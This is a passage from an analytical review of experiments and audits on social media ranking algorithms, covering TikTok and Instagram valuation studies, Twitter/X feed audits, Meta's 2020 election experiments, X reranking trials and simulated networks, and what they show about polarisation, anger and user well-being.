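The evidence for a negative average is stronger for TikTok than for Instagram. Instagram's average of −$6 comes from 235 users whose answers ranged from −$210 to $210, so the true average could plausibly be anywhere from about −$20 to $7. The median Instagram user wanted to be paid $10 for everyone to leave, so the typical user in the sample was glad that Instagram existed. The TikTok average, from 371 users, is clearly below zero.

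Students also gave different answers when asked directly whether they would prefer a world without the app. Only 33% of TikTok users said yes, although 60% had been willing to pay for everyone to leave for four weeks. For Instagram, 57% said yes, more than the 46% who would pay. TikTok therefore looks like the bigger trap for its users when students are asked about money, but Instagram does when they are asked directly. A four-week break is less drastic than a world without the app, which could explain why fewer TikTok users said yes to the direct question, but not why more Instagram users did.

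The results for Maps raise a further doubt about the negative averages for TikTok and Instagram. Bursztyn and colleagues included Maps to check that their questions didn't automatically produce negative values, and its average stayed positive. But that average fell by $32 between the first question and the last. By the end, 26% of users gave Maps a negative value, although only 5% said they would prefer a world without it. If the whole $32 drop came from the questions themselves, adding it back would make the other two averages positive again, at about $8 for TikTok and $26 for Instagram.

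That correction is probably too large, because some students may have had real reasons to want everyone off navigation apps, such as less traffic on quiet streets or fewer people staring at their phones. Even after the full correction, the average student would value using TikTok or Instagram much more than having the platform exist. So the experiment gives good evidence that people value these platforms partly because others use them and being left out is unpleasant, but weaker evidence that the average user would be better off if the platforms vanished.

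Participants also had to imagine a mass deactivation that might never happen. Those in the Instagram survey thought, on average, that there was about a 45% chance it would go ahead. Those who thought it more likely valued Instagram's existence less, at −$19 on average compared with $4 for the others. Bursztyn and colleagues infer that their estimates understate the trap. But people who wanted everyone to leave may have been more inclined to believe it would happen.

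The sample was also unusual. Only 57% of the students who began the TikTok survey, and 46% of those who began the Instagram survey, agreed to take part in a deactivation study. About two-thirds of the final sample were women. People who refuse to consider leaving probably value the platforms more than those who agree. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that older adults may worry less than students about missing out.

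It is also unclear what students thought would replace TikTok. *Measuring Markets for Network Goods* (Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) compared a proposed US ban on TikTok, under which everyone would leave at once, with one person leaving alone. People valued other social apps much more under a ban, presumably because their friends would move to those apps too. A student who would pay to rid the campus of TikTok may therefore want everyone to meet on Instagram rather than give up social media.

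The trap can exist without a ranking algorithm. If a class arranges its parties on Instagram, a student who doesn't use it misses the invitation whether Instagram orders posts by predicted engagement or by time. Ranking could make the trap worse by favouring posts that make people feel they must keep up. In their 2026 policy brief, Bursztyn and colleagues suggest that companies may design feeds and notifications to do this, and they ask regulators to look at such features. They also point out that a company can increase demand by making life worse for non-users, and that TikTok hides comments from people without an account.

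These suggestions are plausible, but the experiment didn't test them, because every student valued the same app with the same feed. A different ranking might have removed most of the trap or none of it. Some of the authors also founded Nomo, a company that encourages groups to take time away from social media together, so they have a commercial interest in one of the remedies they discuss.

### A valuation that changed the feed

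One study shows how researchers could use these methods to examine the feed itself. For years, Facebook has kept a random group of users whose feeds contain no ads. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2025) asked 53,083 users, some with ads and some without, how much money they would want to deactivate their accounts. The amounts did not differ significantly between the two groups. Four of the seven authors worked for Meta.

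The comparison works because both groups name a price for leaving the same platform. Suppose people with feed A want $50 to leave and people with feed B want $60. The value of life without Facebook, V0, should be the same for both groups, so it cancels out when we subtract the prices, and feed B appears to be worth $10 more. If Meta gave the two groups different rankings instead, the same subtraction would estimate how much better one ranking was than the other.

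The result for advertisements may mean that they make the platform only slightly worse for users, or that people naming a price think mainly of their friends and photographs and hardly consider the state of the feed. If the second explanation is true, the method would also miss a large fault in the ranking. A higher price may also mean only that a feed is harder to stop scrolling, so researchers comparing two rankings this way would also need to measure how people felt while using each one.

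## Do engagement-ranked feeds show people what they say they do not want?

Engagement-ranked feeds sometimes show people political posts they say they do not want. On Twitter in early 2023, users rated the political tweets the ranking algorithm chose for them below those in their chronological feed, though they rated the algorithm's selections overall slightly higher. These results come from an audit, in which outsiders record what a feed shows and compare it with, for example, users' survey answers. Such an audit provides evidence about the ranking shortfall only to the extent that survey answers reflect what is good for people, and it does not measure the platform's net value.

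### Two feeds for the same person

Milli and colleagues recruited 806 American Twitter users from an online panel in February 2023. Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets in their ranked feed while an overlay hid the screen. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from accounts the participant followed. Participants then answered questions about the roughly twenty tweets, mixed together in random order.

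Earlier studies had found that emotional tweets get more engagement, but people might simply follow emotional accounts. Comparing two feeds for the same person at the same moment largely rules out that explanation. People might still like the angriest tweets from those accounts best and have no way to ask for them, so the researchers also asked participants, for every tweet, whether they wanted Twitter to show them tweets like it.

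The table gives the difference between the ranked and chronological feeds in standard deviations. A plus sign means the ranked feed scored higher.

| Measure | All tweets | Political tweets only |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Whether the reader wanted tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If scores follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 puts the ranked feed's average above about 68% of the scores in the chronological feed, and a difference of 0.06 puts it above about 52%.

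The ranked feed also contained more hostility towards the other political side (0.24) and more strongly partisan tweets (0.24). Participants felt worse about the other side after reading the ranked feed's tweets (−0.17) and slightly better about their own (0.08). The pattern was similar when the language model GPT-4, rather than the participants, judged the tweets.

The researchers had expected the ranked feed to leave people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, because companies test whether their algorithms bring users back. Participants instead reported more of all four emotions, including happiness (0.12). So the algorithm picked tweets that made people more emotional in general, though anger rose the most.

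### Better liked overall, worse liked on politics

The +0.06 overall and the −0.18 for political tweets are compatible, though defenders of engagement-based ranking can cite the first and critics the second. The algorithm may have chosen better than the chronological feed among tweets about jokes, sport and hobbies, but worse among political tweets. Based on the participants' answers, a feed that kept the algorithm's other choices but took its political tweets from the chronological feed would have scored higher than the algorithm's actual feed. This is evidence of a modest ranking shortfall. The overall gain is also small given that, in Twitter's own experiments, the algorithm got people to spend more time on the platform than the chronological feed did.

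The answers are imperfect evidence of what people want. Someone who says "no" to a tweet insulting their party may be objecting to the insult but still want to know about it. Answering the same questions about twenty tweets is also tiring, although the researchers excluded people who failed attention checks. The participants agreed to let researchers record their feeds, which many users would not do. They were also younger than Twitter users in a 2020 national survey (53% were under 35, against 33%) and more often Democrats (56% against 43%).

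### A feed built from users' answers

Milli and colleagues also used the answers to build a third feed. They scored each tweet a participant had rated as 1 if the person wanted more like it, 0 if they were indifferent and −1 if they did not want more, then kept the ten highest-scoring tweets, breaking ties at random. Tweets in this stated-preference feed expressed more happiness and less anger, partisanship and hostility than those in the engagement-ranked feed.

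Most of the drop in partisanship in the stated-preference feed came from removing tweets by the other side. The feed also contained less abuse of the reader's own side but about as much abuse of their opponents. People rejected posts that attacked their own side, and few objected as much to attacks on their opponents. The stated-preference feed did no better than the engagement-ranked one at improving how readers felt about either side.

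This contrasts with the Facebook audit by Agan and colleagues, in which friends of another race fared better in users' ratings than in the ranking. Milli and colleagues suggest that favouring one's own political side may be partly a considered preference, not just a reflex. If so, better measurement of what users want won't remove it, and a feed could serve its readers well while leaving their political opponents open to abuse.

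The experiment may overstate how much people would exclude posts from the other side. The researchers had only about twenty tweets per person to choose from, and the engagement-based algorithm had picked about half of them. Participants might have welcomed civil posts from their opponents if the pool had contained more. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, the feed became much less hostile without showing people more posts from their own side.

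The pool also limits what the third feed can show about rankings a company could build. That feed was bound to score well on stated preference, because the researchers already had each person's answer about each tweet. A company would have to predict those answers for millions of posts the user has never rated, and some predictions would be wrong. But it would also have far more posts to choose from.

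### Young adults as editors

People can give a different answer when asked to design a whole feed than when asked about single posts. In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation*, Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia (2026) studied Americans aged 19 to 24. Participants first had one minute to scroll through a mock feed of eight news posts and react instinctively. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same kinds, according to what they would like in their ideal feed. They gave significantly more coins to high-quality sources, but their reactions in the mock feed showed no such preference.

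Later, in interviews, participants chose one of three imaginary users (a liberal activist, an undecided eighteen-year-old or a young conservative) and built a feed for that person from fifteen real Facebook posts. They put trustworthy sources near the top. Their order resembled a ranking by total engagement less than a random order did. Yet their feeds mixed left and right about as much as the engagement ranking did, so stated preferences did not narrow the range of views here.

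A person can support a balanced feed in principle and still say no to each hostile post from the other side. Both are stated preferences, and neither study shows which one the person would stand by after thinking it over. Kim and colleagues used imaginary readers to reduce the pressure on participants to look good, but people may choose worthier news for somebody else than they would read themselves.

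The final sample was only twenty people. The researchers wanted to interview people who reacted to low-quality news despite giving it no more than one coin. Of the 38 people who passed the earlier checks, 34 showed this gap, and the researchers dropped the other four. That share is high, but the survey made the gap more likely by having people react instinctively against a timer and then allocate coins deliberately. The result is better evidence that people can choose differently in haste and on reflection than of how often they do so in ordinary scrolling.

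### Posts and values on X

People also have broader priorities, such as tradition or caring for others, that no question about a single tweet would reveal. To compare these priorities with what X's feed promotes, Epstein and colleagues recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Participants rated their own values using the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19. A language model trained on people's judgements of posts then estimated which of those values each post in participants' feeds expressed. The training allowed for people reading the same post differently.

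The researchers looked only at posts from accounts that the participants followed and measured which values made a post more likely to appear in the "For You" feed. Of Schwartz's four groups of values, X's algorithm gave the biggest lift to "conservation", which means tradition, security and conformity. It demoted "self-transcendence", which includes caring for others and protecting nature.

They then calculated how closely each person's order of values matched the order in which the algorithm promoted those values. A rank correlation of 1 means the two orders are the same, 0 means they are unrelated, and −1 means one is the reverse of the other. The table shows the calculation for two invented readers, using the four groups instead of all 19 values.

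| Group of values | Measured lift | Anna's order | Ben's order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conservation | +0.133 | 3 | 1 |
| Openness to change | +0.034 | 2 | 2 |
| Self-enhancement, such as power and success | −0.036 | 4 | 4 |
| Self-transcendence | −0.054 | 1 | 3 |
| Correlation with the lift | | −0.4 | 0.8 |

Among the real participants, the average correlation was −0.150. The posts available from the accounts they followed correlated positively with their values, at 0.302. People had therefore chosen accounts that broadly shared their values, but the algorithm tended to promote those accounts' posts when they fitted the person's values less well.

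A correlation of −0.150 is weak, and it doesn't mean that most posts in a feed conflicted with the reader's values. If the available posts match a person's values fairly well, a feed ranked slightly against those values may still match them. People may also want to see posts that don't match their values. Someone who puts caring first, for example, may still want to read about crime in their street. Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, who built a tool that re-ranks X feeds by values the user chooses, found that its order had almost no correlation with X's own (0.06 on average). X's ranking therefore seems closer to being unrelated to users' values than opposed to them.

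### Why Democrats had the larger mismatch

The average correlation was −0.229 for Democrats and −0.041 for Republicans. In a second, preregistered study, Epstein and colleagues again found a negative average correlation for Democrats (−0.199) but a slightly positive one for Republicans (0.037). A mismatch is therefore well supported for Democrats but not for Republicans. Participants of both parties overestimated how well the feed suited their values.

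The lift for each value is measured across many users' feeds, so the algorithm could produce this gap without treating the parties differently. The table applies the same lift to Anna and Ben, but it suits Ben much better. If Democrats tend to rank tradition and security lower than Republicans do, a feed that promotes those values to everyone will suit Democrats less well.

An earlier analysis of the feeds Milli's team collected shows how such a general tilt could arise. In *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court*, Efstratiou, Duskin and colleagues (2025) examined which accounts reached the most people. Because the original sample leaned heavily left, they matched 188 right-leaning participants with 188 similar left-leaning ones. Right-leaning accounts gained more visibility from the ranked feed than other accounts, whether the reader was a Democrat, a Republican or an independent.

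Elon Musk, who had recently bought the company, appeared in the chronological feeds of 94 of the 376 participants and in the ranked feeds of 179. Six news organisations, including the New York Times, the BBC and Fox News, were among the ten most widely seen accounts in the chronological feeds, but none of the six was in the top ten in the ranked feeds.

The advantage of right-leaning accounts disappeared once Efstratiou and colleagues controlled for how agitating an account's posts were, whether Musk had replied to or retweeted it, and whether Twitter had verified it. This suggests that the algorithm favored agitating posts and closeness to Musk, and that right-leaning accounts happened to have more of both. But the analysis is observational, and it measures which accounts people saw, not whether they wanted to see them.

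### The part played by replies

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies explain much of the mismatch, since people may reply to a post because they object to it, and the algorithm counts the reply in the post's favour. Posts that participants liked or reposted tended to match their values. The correlations for likes were 0.254 for Democrats and 0.222 for Republicans, and those for reposts were higher. The correlations for replies were close to zero (−0.070 for Democrats and 0.056 for Republicans).

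Some accounts of the study go further. Stanford HAI's *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), a news article from the university institute that partly funded the work, says that users are more likely to engage with content they disagree with. The paper's figures on likes and reposts suggest the opposite, and only 6.8% of the reactions were replies.

That small share makes the explanation plausible but hard to test. The researchers recorded 961 reactions from 149 people over 24 hours, and only about 65 were replies, divided between two parties. Replies also can't be the full explanation. Republicans' likes, reposts and replies all matched their values at least slightly, yet the algorithm's tilt did not match those values in the first study. This may be partly because the algorithm also learns from other users. Posts that were popular across the platform fitted participants' values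 less well than the posts they liked or reposted.

Li and Gao read replies in nearly the opposite way, as a sign of thought, because replying takes more effort than tapping a heart. Among election tweets with the same total engagement, replies made up 46.4% of the reactions to tweets linking to credible sources, compared with 33.0% for tweets linking to unreliable ones. Replies can therefore be a fair sign that a post links to a credible source, even if they are a poor sign that people want to see it.

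Nikita Bier, formerly X's head of product, has confirmed part of the explanation. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), he said the company knew that "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". He added that in July 2026 X had multiplied the predicted-reply score by fifteen for friends' posts, and that this had cut ragebait by an order of magnitude. If he is right, X has since reduced the fault the study describes. His statement also suggests that the company saw the fault as a bad measurement rather than something it wanted to keep. Epstein told 404 Media that he couldn't yet explain the difference between the parties. There may be more right-wing content on X, or Democrats may argue more often with posts they dislike.

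### Instagram, TikTok and YouTube

All the feed recordings so far come from Twitter and X, where politics is prominent and the ranking formula has weighted replies heavily. The results may not apply to a platform where people mostly watch short videos alone.

Meta has published some evidence from Instagram, which shows users a list of interests inferred from their behaviour and lets them correct it. *CLEAR* (Guo, Mirghaderi and colleagues, 2026) reports that 393 users rated 7,261 of these interests and accepted about 88.5%. In 41% of the rejections, the user had viewed such content without being interested in it. This is the inversion problem in practice, but it affected only about one in twenty of the rated interests. The true rate of bad guesses is probably higher, because Meta filters out weakly supported guesses before users see them.

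Users can also add interests. Instagram users liked 11.55% of the recommended videos that matched an interest they had added, compared with 9.90% of other recommendations. They were also more likely to ask for more of the matching videos than for less. Yet they watched them for 10% less time than other recommendations and skipped them slightly more often. Whether an engagement-ranked feed favors what people say they want can therefore depend on which kind of engagement the company counts. Ranking by likes would move these videos up, while ranking by viewing time might move them down.

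The shorter viewing time doesn't prove that the other videos held people against their better judgement. When someone declares a new interest, the system has little history to go on and may pick the wrong videos about it. Some people may also like the idea of painting more than watching others paint. But Guo and colleagues show that ordinary ranking often fails to act on what people ask for. When Meta switched off, for a random group of users, the feature that serves videos matching declared interests, the share of new interests that received a matching video the same day fell by 33.5 percentage points.

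In *When 'For You' Isn't For You*, Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when a TikTok user asks for less of something. They ran automated accounts that watched videos about cooking, fitness or sports betting and skipped everything else. Within 200 videos, 38% to 44.5% of the feed was on the chosen topic. They then copied each account's viewing history to new accounts to try different responses from the same starting point.

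In a trial with cooking videos, cooking made up 30.5% of the feed for accounts that kept watching them and 16% for accounts that began to skip them. It made up 4.75% for accounts that pressed "Not Interested", about as little as for an account with no history. These accounts had watched each cooking video before pressing the button, so TikTok gave more weight to the stated preference than to the behaviour. Over fifteen longer runs, pressing the button worked better than skipping in ten and about as well in the other five. The button isn't easy to find, though, because users have to hold down on the video or open the "Share" menu.

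When accounts that had been skipping their old topic began watching it again, the topic returned in all five cooking runs, four of the five fitness runs and two of the five betting runs. People who had changed their minds would welcome this, but for someone trying to give up gambling, a single evening's lapse could bring back the videos they had spent weeks getting rid of. TikTok's records would look the same in both cases. The test can't show which is more common, because automated accounts have no wishes.

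Audits that use automated accounts also go out of date quickly. *Revisiting Algorithmic Audits of TikTok* (2025) reports that earlier TikTok findings were hard to reproduce and held only for a short time. *Efficient Data Retrieval and Comparative Bias Analysis of Recommendation Algorithms* (2025) found that YouTube's recommendations led towards videos with more engagement, especially among short videos. That shows what YouTube promotes, but a popular video may also be what a viewer would have asked for.

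### A comparison that past recommendations have shaped

Most audits of Twitter and X start from the accounts a person follows, which is a problem because the ranked feed also includes strangers' posts. In the results from Milli's team, some of the algorithm's small overall advantage may come from good posts by strangers, and some of its disadvantage on politics may come from bad ones. Epstein's team avoided this problem by leaving out strangers' posts, so their result doesn't measure how well those posts suit people.

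The other problem, which is harder to avoid, is that the algorithm also shapes the chronological feed, because people discover many of the accounts they follow through recommendations. If a woman followed five combative commentators last year after the ranked feed kept showing her their tweets, those commentators now appear in her chronological feed too. Comparing the two feeds therefore understates how much anger the algorithm has added to her reading. Authors who have learned to write for the algorithm add to this understatement, because their tweets also reach people who never open the ranked feed.

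The bias can also favour critics of the ranked feed. If that feed introduced the same woman to an astronomer whose posts she loves, those posts now raise the score of her chronological feed, although she would not have found them without the algorithm. An audit that records both feeds on a single day can't distinguish the accounts she found on her own from those the algorithm introduced.

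## What happens to people when the ranking changes and the service stays?

Changing a social network's ranking changes what people see and often how long they stay. In some experiments it has also changed their political opinions or their feelings about the other party, but no experiment has found an effect on life satisfaction. Participants keep their accounts and contacts, and researchers vary only the feed, so the difference between groups estimates how much better or worse one ranking is than another. An audit of what people see can't provide that estimate.

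### Facebook and Instagram in chronological order

*How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run with Meta during the 2020 US presidential election. From 24 September to 23 December, a random group of consenting Facebook and Instagram users got a chronological feed, while others kept the usual algorithm.

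Guess and colleagues found that people with the chronological feed spent substantially less time on the platforms and were less active there. These users also saw more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources, but on Facebook they saw fewer uncivil posts and slurs. The researchers detected no effect on users' political attitudes or on polarisation.

The results don't favour either side of the argument about ranking. The algorithm kept people on the platforms for longer, which could mean they found better posts or found it harder to stop. It showed them less content from untrustworthy sources but more abuse. The lack of an effect on attitudes doesn't show that the ranking served people well, because a feed can waste someone's time without changing their politics.

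Researchers also dispute which version of the algorithm the experiment tested. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024), in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, pointed out that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election, partly to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. Guess and colleagues had not reported these changes. Using separate data from Meta, the critics found that untrustworthy sources' share of news views on Facebook fell by about 24% after election day, when more than half of the experiment was still to run. The comparison group may therefore have had an unusually careful version of the algorithm.

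The criticism weakens the finding on untrustworthy posts but probably doesn't reverse it. Suppose such posts made up 10% of the chronological feed. Guess and colleagues found that the share was 40.9% lower in the ranked feed, which would make it 5.9%. If the emergency changes had cut that share by 24% throughout, the ordinary algorithm would have shown about 7.8%, still below the chronological feed's 10%. This check is rough because the two teams defined "untrustworthy" differently and a surge of election falsehoods may have hidden part of the drop.

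The emergency changes could also have hidden an effect on attitudes, if the ordinary algorithm would have polarised people more. Bagchi and colleagues didn't test this, but they showed that outsiders can't fully interpret a ranking experiment unless the company discloses how the ranking changed during the experiment. Courthouse News reports that the journal *Science* published their critique alongside an editorial and a letter from the original researchers.

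### Switching X's algorithm on and off

Guess and colleagues took the algorithm away from people who already had it. Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026), in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, also gave it to people who had been using the chronological feed. In the summer of 2023, they paid 4,965 active American users of X to stay on either the algorithmic "For You" feed or the chronological one, assigned at random, for about seven weeks. Before the experiment, 76% had been using the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so some people in each group had to switch.

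The table compares people who switched feeds with people who started on the same feed and stayed on it. The figures are in standard deviations, and an asterisk marks statistical significance.

| Outcome | Switching the algorithm on | Switching it off |
|---|---|---|
| Engagement with X | +0.14* | −0.06 |
| Conservative views on policy and current events | +0.12* | +0.02 |
| Partisanship and hostility towards the other party | 0.00 | 0.00 |
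| Dissatisfaction with life | +0.03 | +0.01 |

A shift of 0.12 is modest, enough to move someone from the middle of a line of 100 people, arranged from most liberal to most conservative, to about 55th place. On individual questions, people who switched the algorithm on were 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably. Republicans and independents seem to account for most of the change, though the sample was too small to test this reliably.

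Switching the algorithm off did not move opinions back. The group that switched it off was about three times as large as the other (3,759 people against 1,206), so the estimate is precise enough to rule out a reversal of around 0.12. The lack of an effect matches what Guess and colleagues found on Facebook and Instagram. Their result couldn't establish that the algorithm had never affected opinions, because opinions it had already changed might not move back.

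### Why switching it off changed so little

Gauthier and colleagues attribute the difference to the accounts people began to follow. A browser extension recorded what some participants would see in each feed. News outlets supplied 26.7% of the posts in the chronological feeds and 11.3% in the algorithmic ones. The algorithmic feeds had a larger share of posts from political activists (27.3%, compared with 21.5% in the chronological feeds) and of posts with a conservative slant (17.1%, compared with 14.6%).

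Some people who switched the algorithm on then followed the activists it had added to their feeds. Among people who shared their account names, 11.7% of those who switched it on followed conservative accounts by the end, compared with 8.0% of those who stayed on the chronological feed. The researchers found no matching rise in follows of liberal accounts.

Following an account also changes the chronological feed. After people had spent seven weeks with the algorithm, their chronological feeds contained 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched to it. The two groups' chronological feeds had shown no such difference beforehand. Someone who then turned the algorithm off would still see the accounts it had introduced. Most participants who turned it off had already been using it when the study began, and they didn't change the kinds of accounts they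 followed.

Random assignment gives good evidence that the algorithm changed both opinions and follows. The evidence that the follows made the opinions last is weaker, because the researchers didn't turn the algorithm on and then off for the same people. They inferred the effect of turning it off from people who had chosen or accepted it long before. Those people may differ from the minority who had chosen a chronological feed, for example in how much they like to control what they read. Adjusting for age, education and other recorded traits left the results much the same, but the researchers acknowledge that this can't remove differences nobody measured.

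The explanation may also fit Facebook less well than X. People on Facebook mostly connect with friends and relatives, whom they would know without any algorithm, so past rankings have probably shaped their contacts less.

A change in someone's opinions isn't in itself a ranking shortfall, since the reader might be glad to have learned something. The experiment measured people's opinions, but not whether they would endorse the change if they knew how the feed had caused it.

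### Moving hostile posts up or down

Switching between X's two feeds changes thousands of posts at once, so it can't show which posts matter. *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) describes a ten-day experiment that changed the position of one kind of post. The researchers recruited 1,256 X users during the 2024 US presidential campaign. They didn't need the company's help because their browser extension rearranged each feed as it loaded.

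An earlier version of the paper, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the method in detail. A language model checked every political post for eight features, such as support for political violence, opposition to cooperation between the parties and dislike of the other side. Posts with at least four of these features made up about a tenth of the average feed. After three days without changes, the extension pushed these posts far down some people's feeds, so they saw 91% fewer of them. In a parallel experiment, it inserted more of them at random places in the feed, so people saw 23% more.

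A week later, participants rated how warmly they felt towards supporters of the other party on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than their comparison group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 points colder. Short surveys inside the feed also asked about emotions on a 100-point scale. People who saw fewer hostile posts were 5.1 points less angry and 3.7 points less sad while scrolling, and people who saw more were angrier and sadder by similar amounts. The researchers found no effect on emotions when they asked again after the experiment.

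This is stronger evidence about ranking than the anger that Milli and colleagues recorded in Twitter's feed, because here the researchers caused the change by moving posts. It also suggests why other experiments may miss emotional effects. If the anger fades soon after people close the app, a questionnaire at the end of the month won't detect it, even if they were angry for part of every day.

The evidence on whether people used X less is inconsistent, but any change was small. The 2024 version of the paper reports no significant change in likes or time spent, while The Decoder's *Study shows how feed ranking shapes political hostility* reports that people shown fewer hostile posts spent slightly less time on X and liked fewer posts.

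### Are users more to blame than the ranking?

People may seek out hostile and partisan posts, befriend others who share them, and behave much the same however the feed is ordered. The experiments with Meta give this view some support. Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Andy Guess, notes that attitudes also didn't change when researchers showed people fewer reshared posts or fewer posts from like-minded sources. Its introduction concludes that "we may not be able to blame the algorithm for our polarization".

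A later study from the same collaboration had similar results. *Meta-backed research finds exposure to untrustworthy social media is rare* (UTS, 2026), a commentary on the study, reports that most users seldom saw posts from sources that repeatedly published falsehoods, and that removing those posts didn't measurably change anyone's beliefs. The commentator, a misinformation researcher, worries that technology companies will use the result to clear themselves of blame.

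Research on YouTube has found evidence against a "rabbit hole", in which recommendations lead ordinary viewers towards ever more extreme videos. In 2023, Annie Chen, Brendan Nyhan and colleagues found that people who watched extremist channels mostly subscribed to them already or arrived through links on other websites. Homa Hosseinmardi and colleagues later used automated accounts to separate the recommender's influence from viewers' own choices. The accounts copied real people's viewing histories, then followed YouTube's recommendations, which on average led to less partisan videos than those people had chosen for themselves.

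These studies are good evidence against the simple story that the algorithm turns moderates into extremists. They provide less evidence about where subscriptions come from. If YouTube works like X, some viewers may have subscribed after an earlier recommendation, and a study that starts with their present subscriptions would count those subscriptions as entirely the viewers' own choice. The studies also concern extreme politics, which is a small part of what people watch. A recommender that keeps viewers away from extremists could still show them cooking videos late into the night.

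### A simulated network

Larooij and Törnberg (2025), in *Can We Fix Social Media?*, make a more general case against blaming the algorithm. They built a social network of 500 simulated users. A language model played each one, using a biography based on a real respondent to an American election survey. At each of 10,000 steps, a user could write a post about the news, repost something or follow someone.

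The network soon developed three familiar problems. About 92% of follower links connected users on the same political side. The most popular tenth of users had at least three-quarters of all followers. More partisan users also attracted slightly more followers and reposts (a correlation of about 0.1). Larooij and Törnberg conclude that such problems can arise without recommendation algorithms or engagement optimisation, because people repost what provokes them and reposts determine who gains followers.

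Their set-up weakens part of that conclusion. Each user saw ten posts at a time, five from accounts the user followed and five from strangers whose posts already had many reposts. This is a simple form of engagement-based ranking. When the researchers showed strangers' posts in chronological order instead, the largest following fell from about 203 users to 56. So the ranking caused much of the inequality in attention.

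Users still followed their own side almost exclusively under chronological order, so the ranking did not cause the political separation. Partisanship and popularity also became more closely related. A ranking that favoured posts showing empathy and reasoning did better, but about 87% of links between users still stayed within one side. Larooij and Törnberg tested more extreme versions of these rankings than a real company would probably adopt, so the small gains support their claim that the causes lie partly in how people choose whom to follow.

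The simulation can't establish how real people behave. Language models may exaggerate how readily people sort themselves by party, because a biography that mentions someone's party is an obvious cue. Larooij and Törnberg warn against treating their findings as definitive, and their later review of the method is titled *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*. Another simulation suggests that ranking has a stronger effect. In *Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026), 13,835 simulated users engaged more with verified news when it moved to the top of their feeds, and this worked better than adding more news or having celebrities share it. The researchers, at least one of whom works at Meta, checked only the effect of adding news against an experiment on people.

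Experiments also show effects that users' tastes alone can't explain. *Engagement-based algorithms disrupt human social norm learning* reports four studies in which 7,295 people read a simulated feed under different rankings. Engagement-based ranking showed them more moralising and emotional posts that favoured their own political side. They came to think such posts were more normal than they were, which made them more willing to write some themselves. The ranking responds to what users react to, but it also changes what they think other people approve of.

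Users' tastes can explain part of what is wrong with a feed, but the company is still responsible for the rest. Suppose a feed contains 30 insults a day, and would still contain 20 under the best feasible ranking because people enjoy writing and sharing them. The company is responsible for the other 10 because it could have prevented them.

### Rankings designed to reduce hostility

Most of these experiments are short, and few measure whether users are better off. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a six-month experiment that did measure this. From September 2024 to February 2025, the experiment tested five new rankings on 9,386 Americans who used Facebook, Reddit or X on a computer. A browser extension rearranged, removed or added posts as the page loaded.

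Two of the rankings raised posts that showed qualities such as curiosity and compassion, and one of these also lowered posts with insults or outrage. Another replaced political posts with ones that a language model predicted both Republicans and Democrats would value. A fourth favored posts that broke political stereotypes, such as a liberal taking a typically conservative position. The fifth added news from 95 credible sources with a range of political views.

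Taken together, the five rankings reduced polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's feelings about their own party and the other one narrowed by about 1.5 points out of 100. The researchers tested ten main outcomes, so a single result this close to the usual threshold for significance could be due to chance. However, Piccardi and colleagues had found a change of similar size using a different method. Participants' well-being did not change. Even the ranking that added news had no significant effect on how much people knew about the news.

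Participants also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms (−0.038). The rankings that added news and challenged stereotypes caused most of the decline. Stray and colleagues suggest that negative news may have upset people, that they may have disliked posts that contradicted their assumptions, or that the new posts may have pushed out ones they valued. The ranking that promoted constructive posts and demoted outrage reduced polarisation without a significant decline in users' experience.

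This experiment suggests that not every alternative to engagement-based ranking is better for users. The researchers chose most of the rankings to improve relations between political groups, and a feed can benefit the public in this way while becoming slightly less pleasant for the user to read.

The Bluesky experiment was more encouraging, as people enjoyed a redesigned feed more than an engagement-based one. Kellogg Insight's *Can We Take the Doom Out of Scrolling?* reports that after the election the engagement-based feed contained 57.3% more political posts than a chronological feed. Part of the gain in enjoyment may therefore have come from seeing less politics, whatever its tone.

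The setting was artificial, however. In comments published with Brady (2026), *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, reviewers of the original plan noted that participants would open anonymous accounts on an unfamiliar network without their friends or family. One reviewer asked what would stop people from logging in twice a day, liking the first post and leaving. People who do that may enjoy a calmer feed without missing anything, whereas someone on Facebook might miss a cousin's news.

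### What a null result for well-being leaves open

Neither Gauthier and colleagues nor Stray and colleagues found that a different ranking made people happier or more satisfied. People who gave up X's algorithm for seven weeks, for example, felt no better about their lives. These results count against the strongest accusation, that engagement-based ranking makes its users miserable and a simple change would fix this.

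Based on the figures that Gauthier and colleagues report, switching X's algorithm off could plausibly have improved satisfaction by at most about 0.03 standard deviations. Leaving Facebook for six weeks improved a related measure by 0.060. So for people used to X's algorithm, moving to a chronological feed probably does little for overall satisfaction. The estimate for switching the algorithm on is much less precise. It is compatible with anything from a slight improvement to a decline of 0.10, which is larger than the gain from leaving Facebook.

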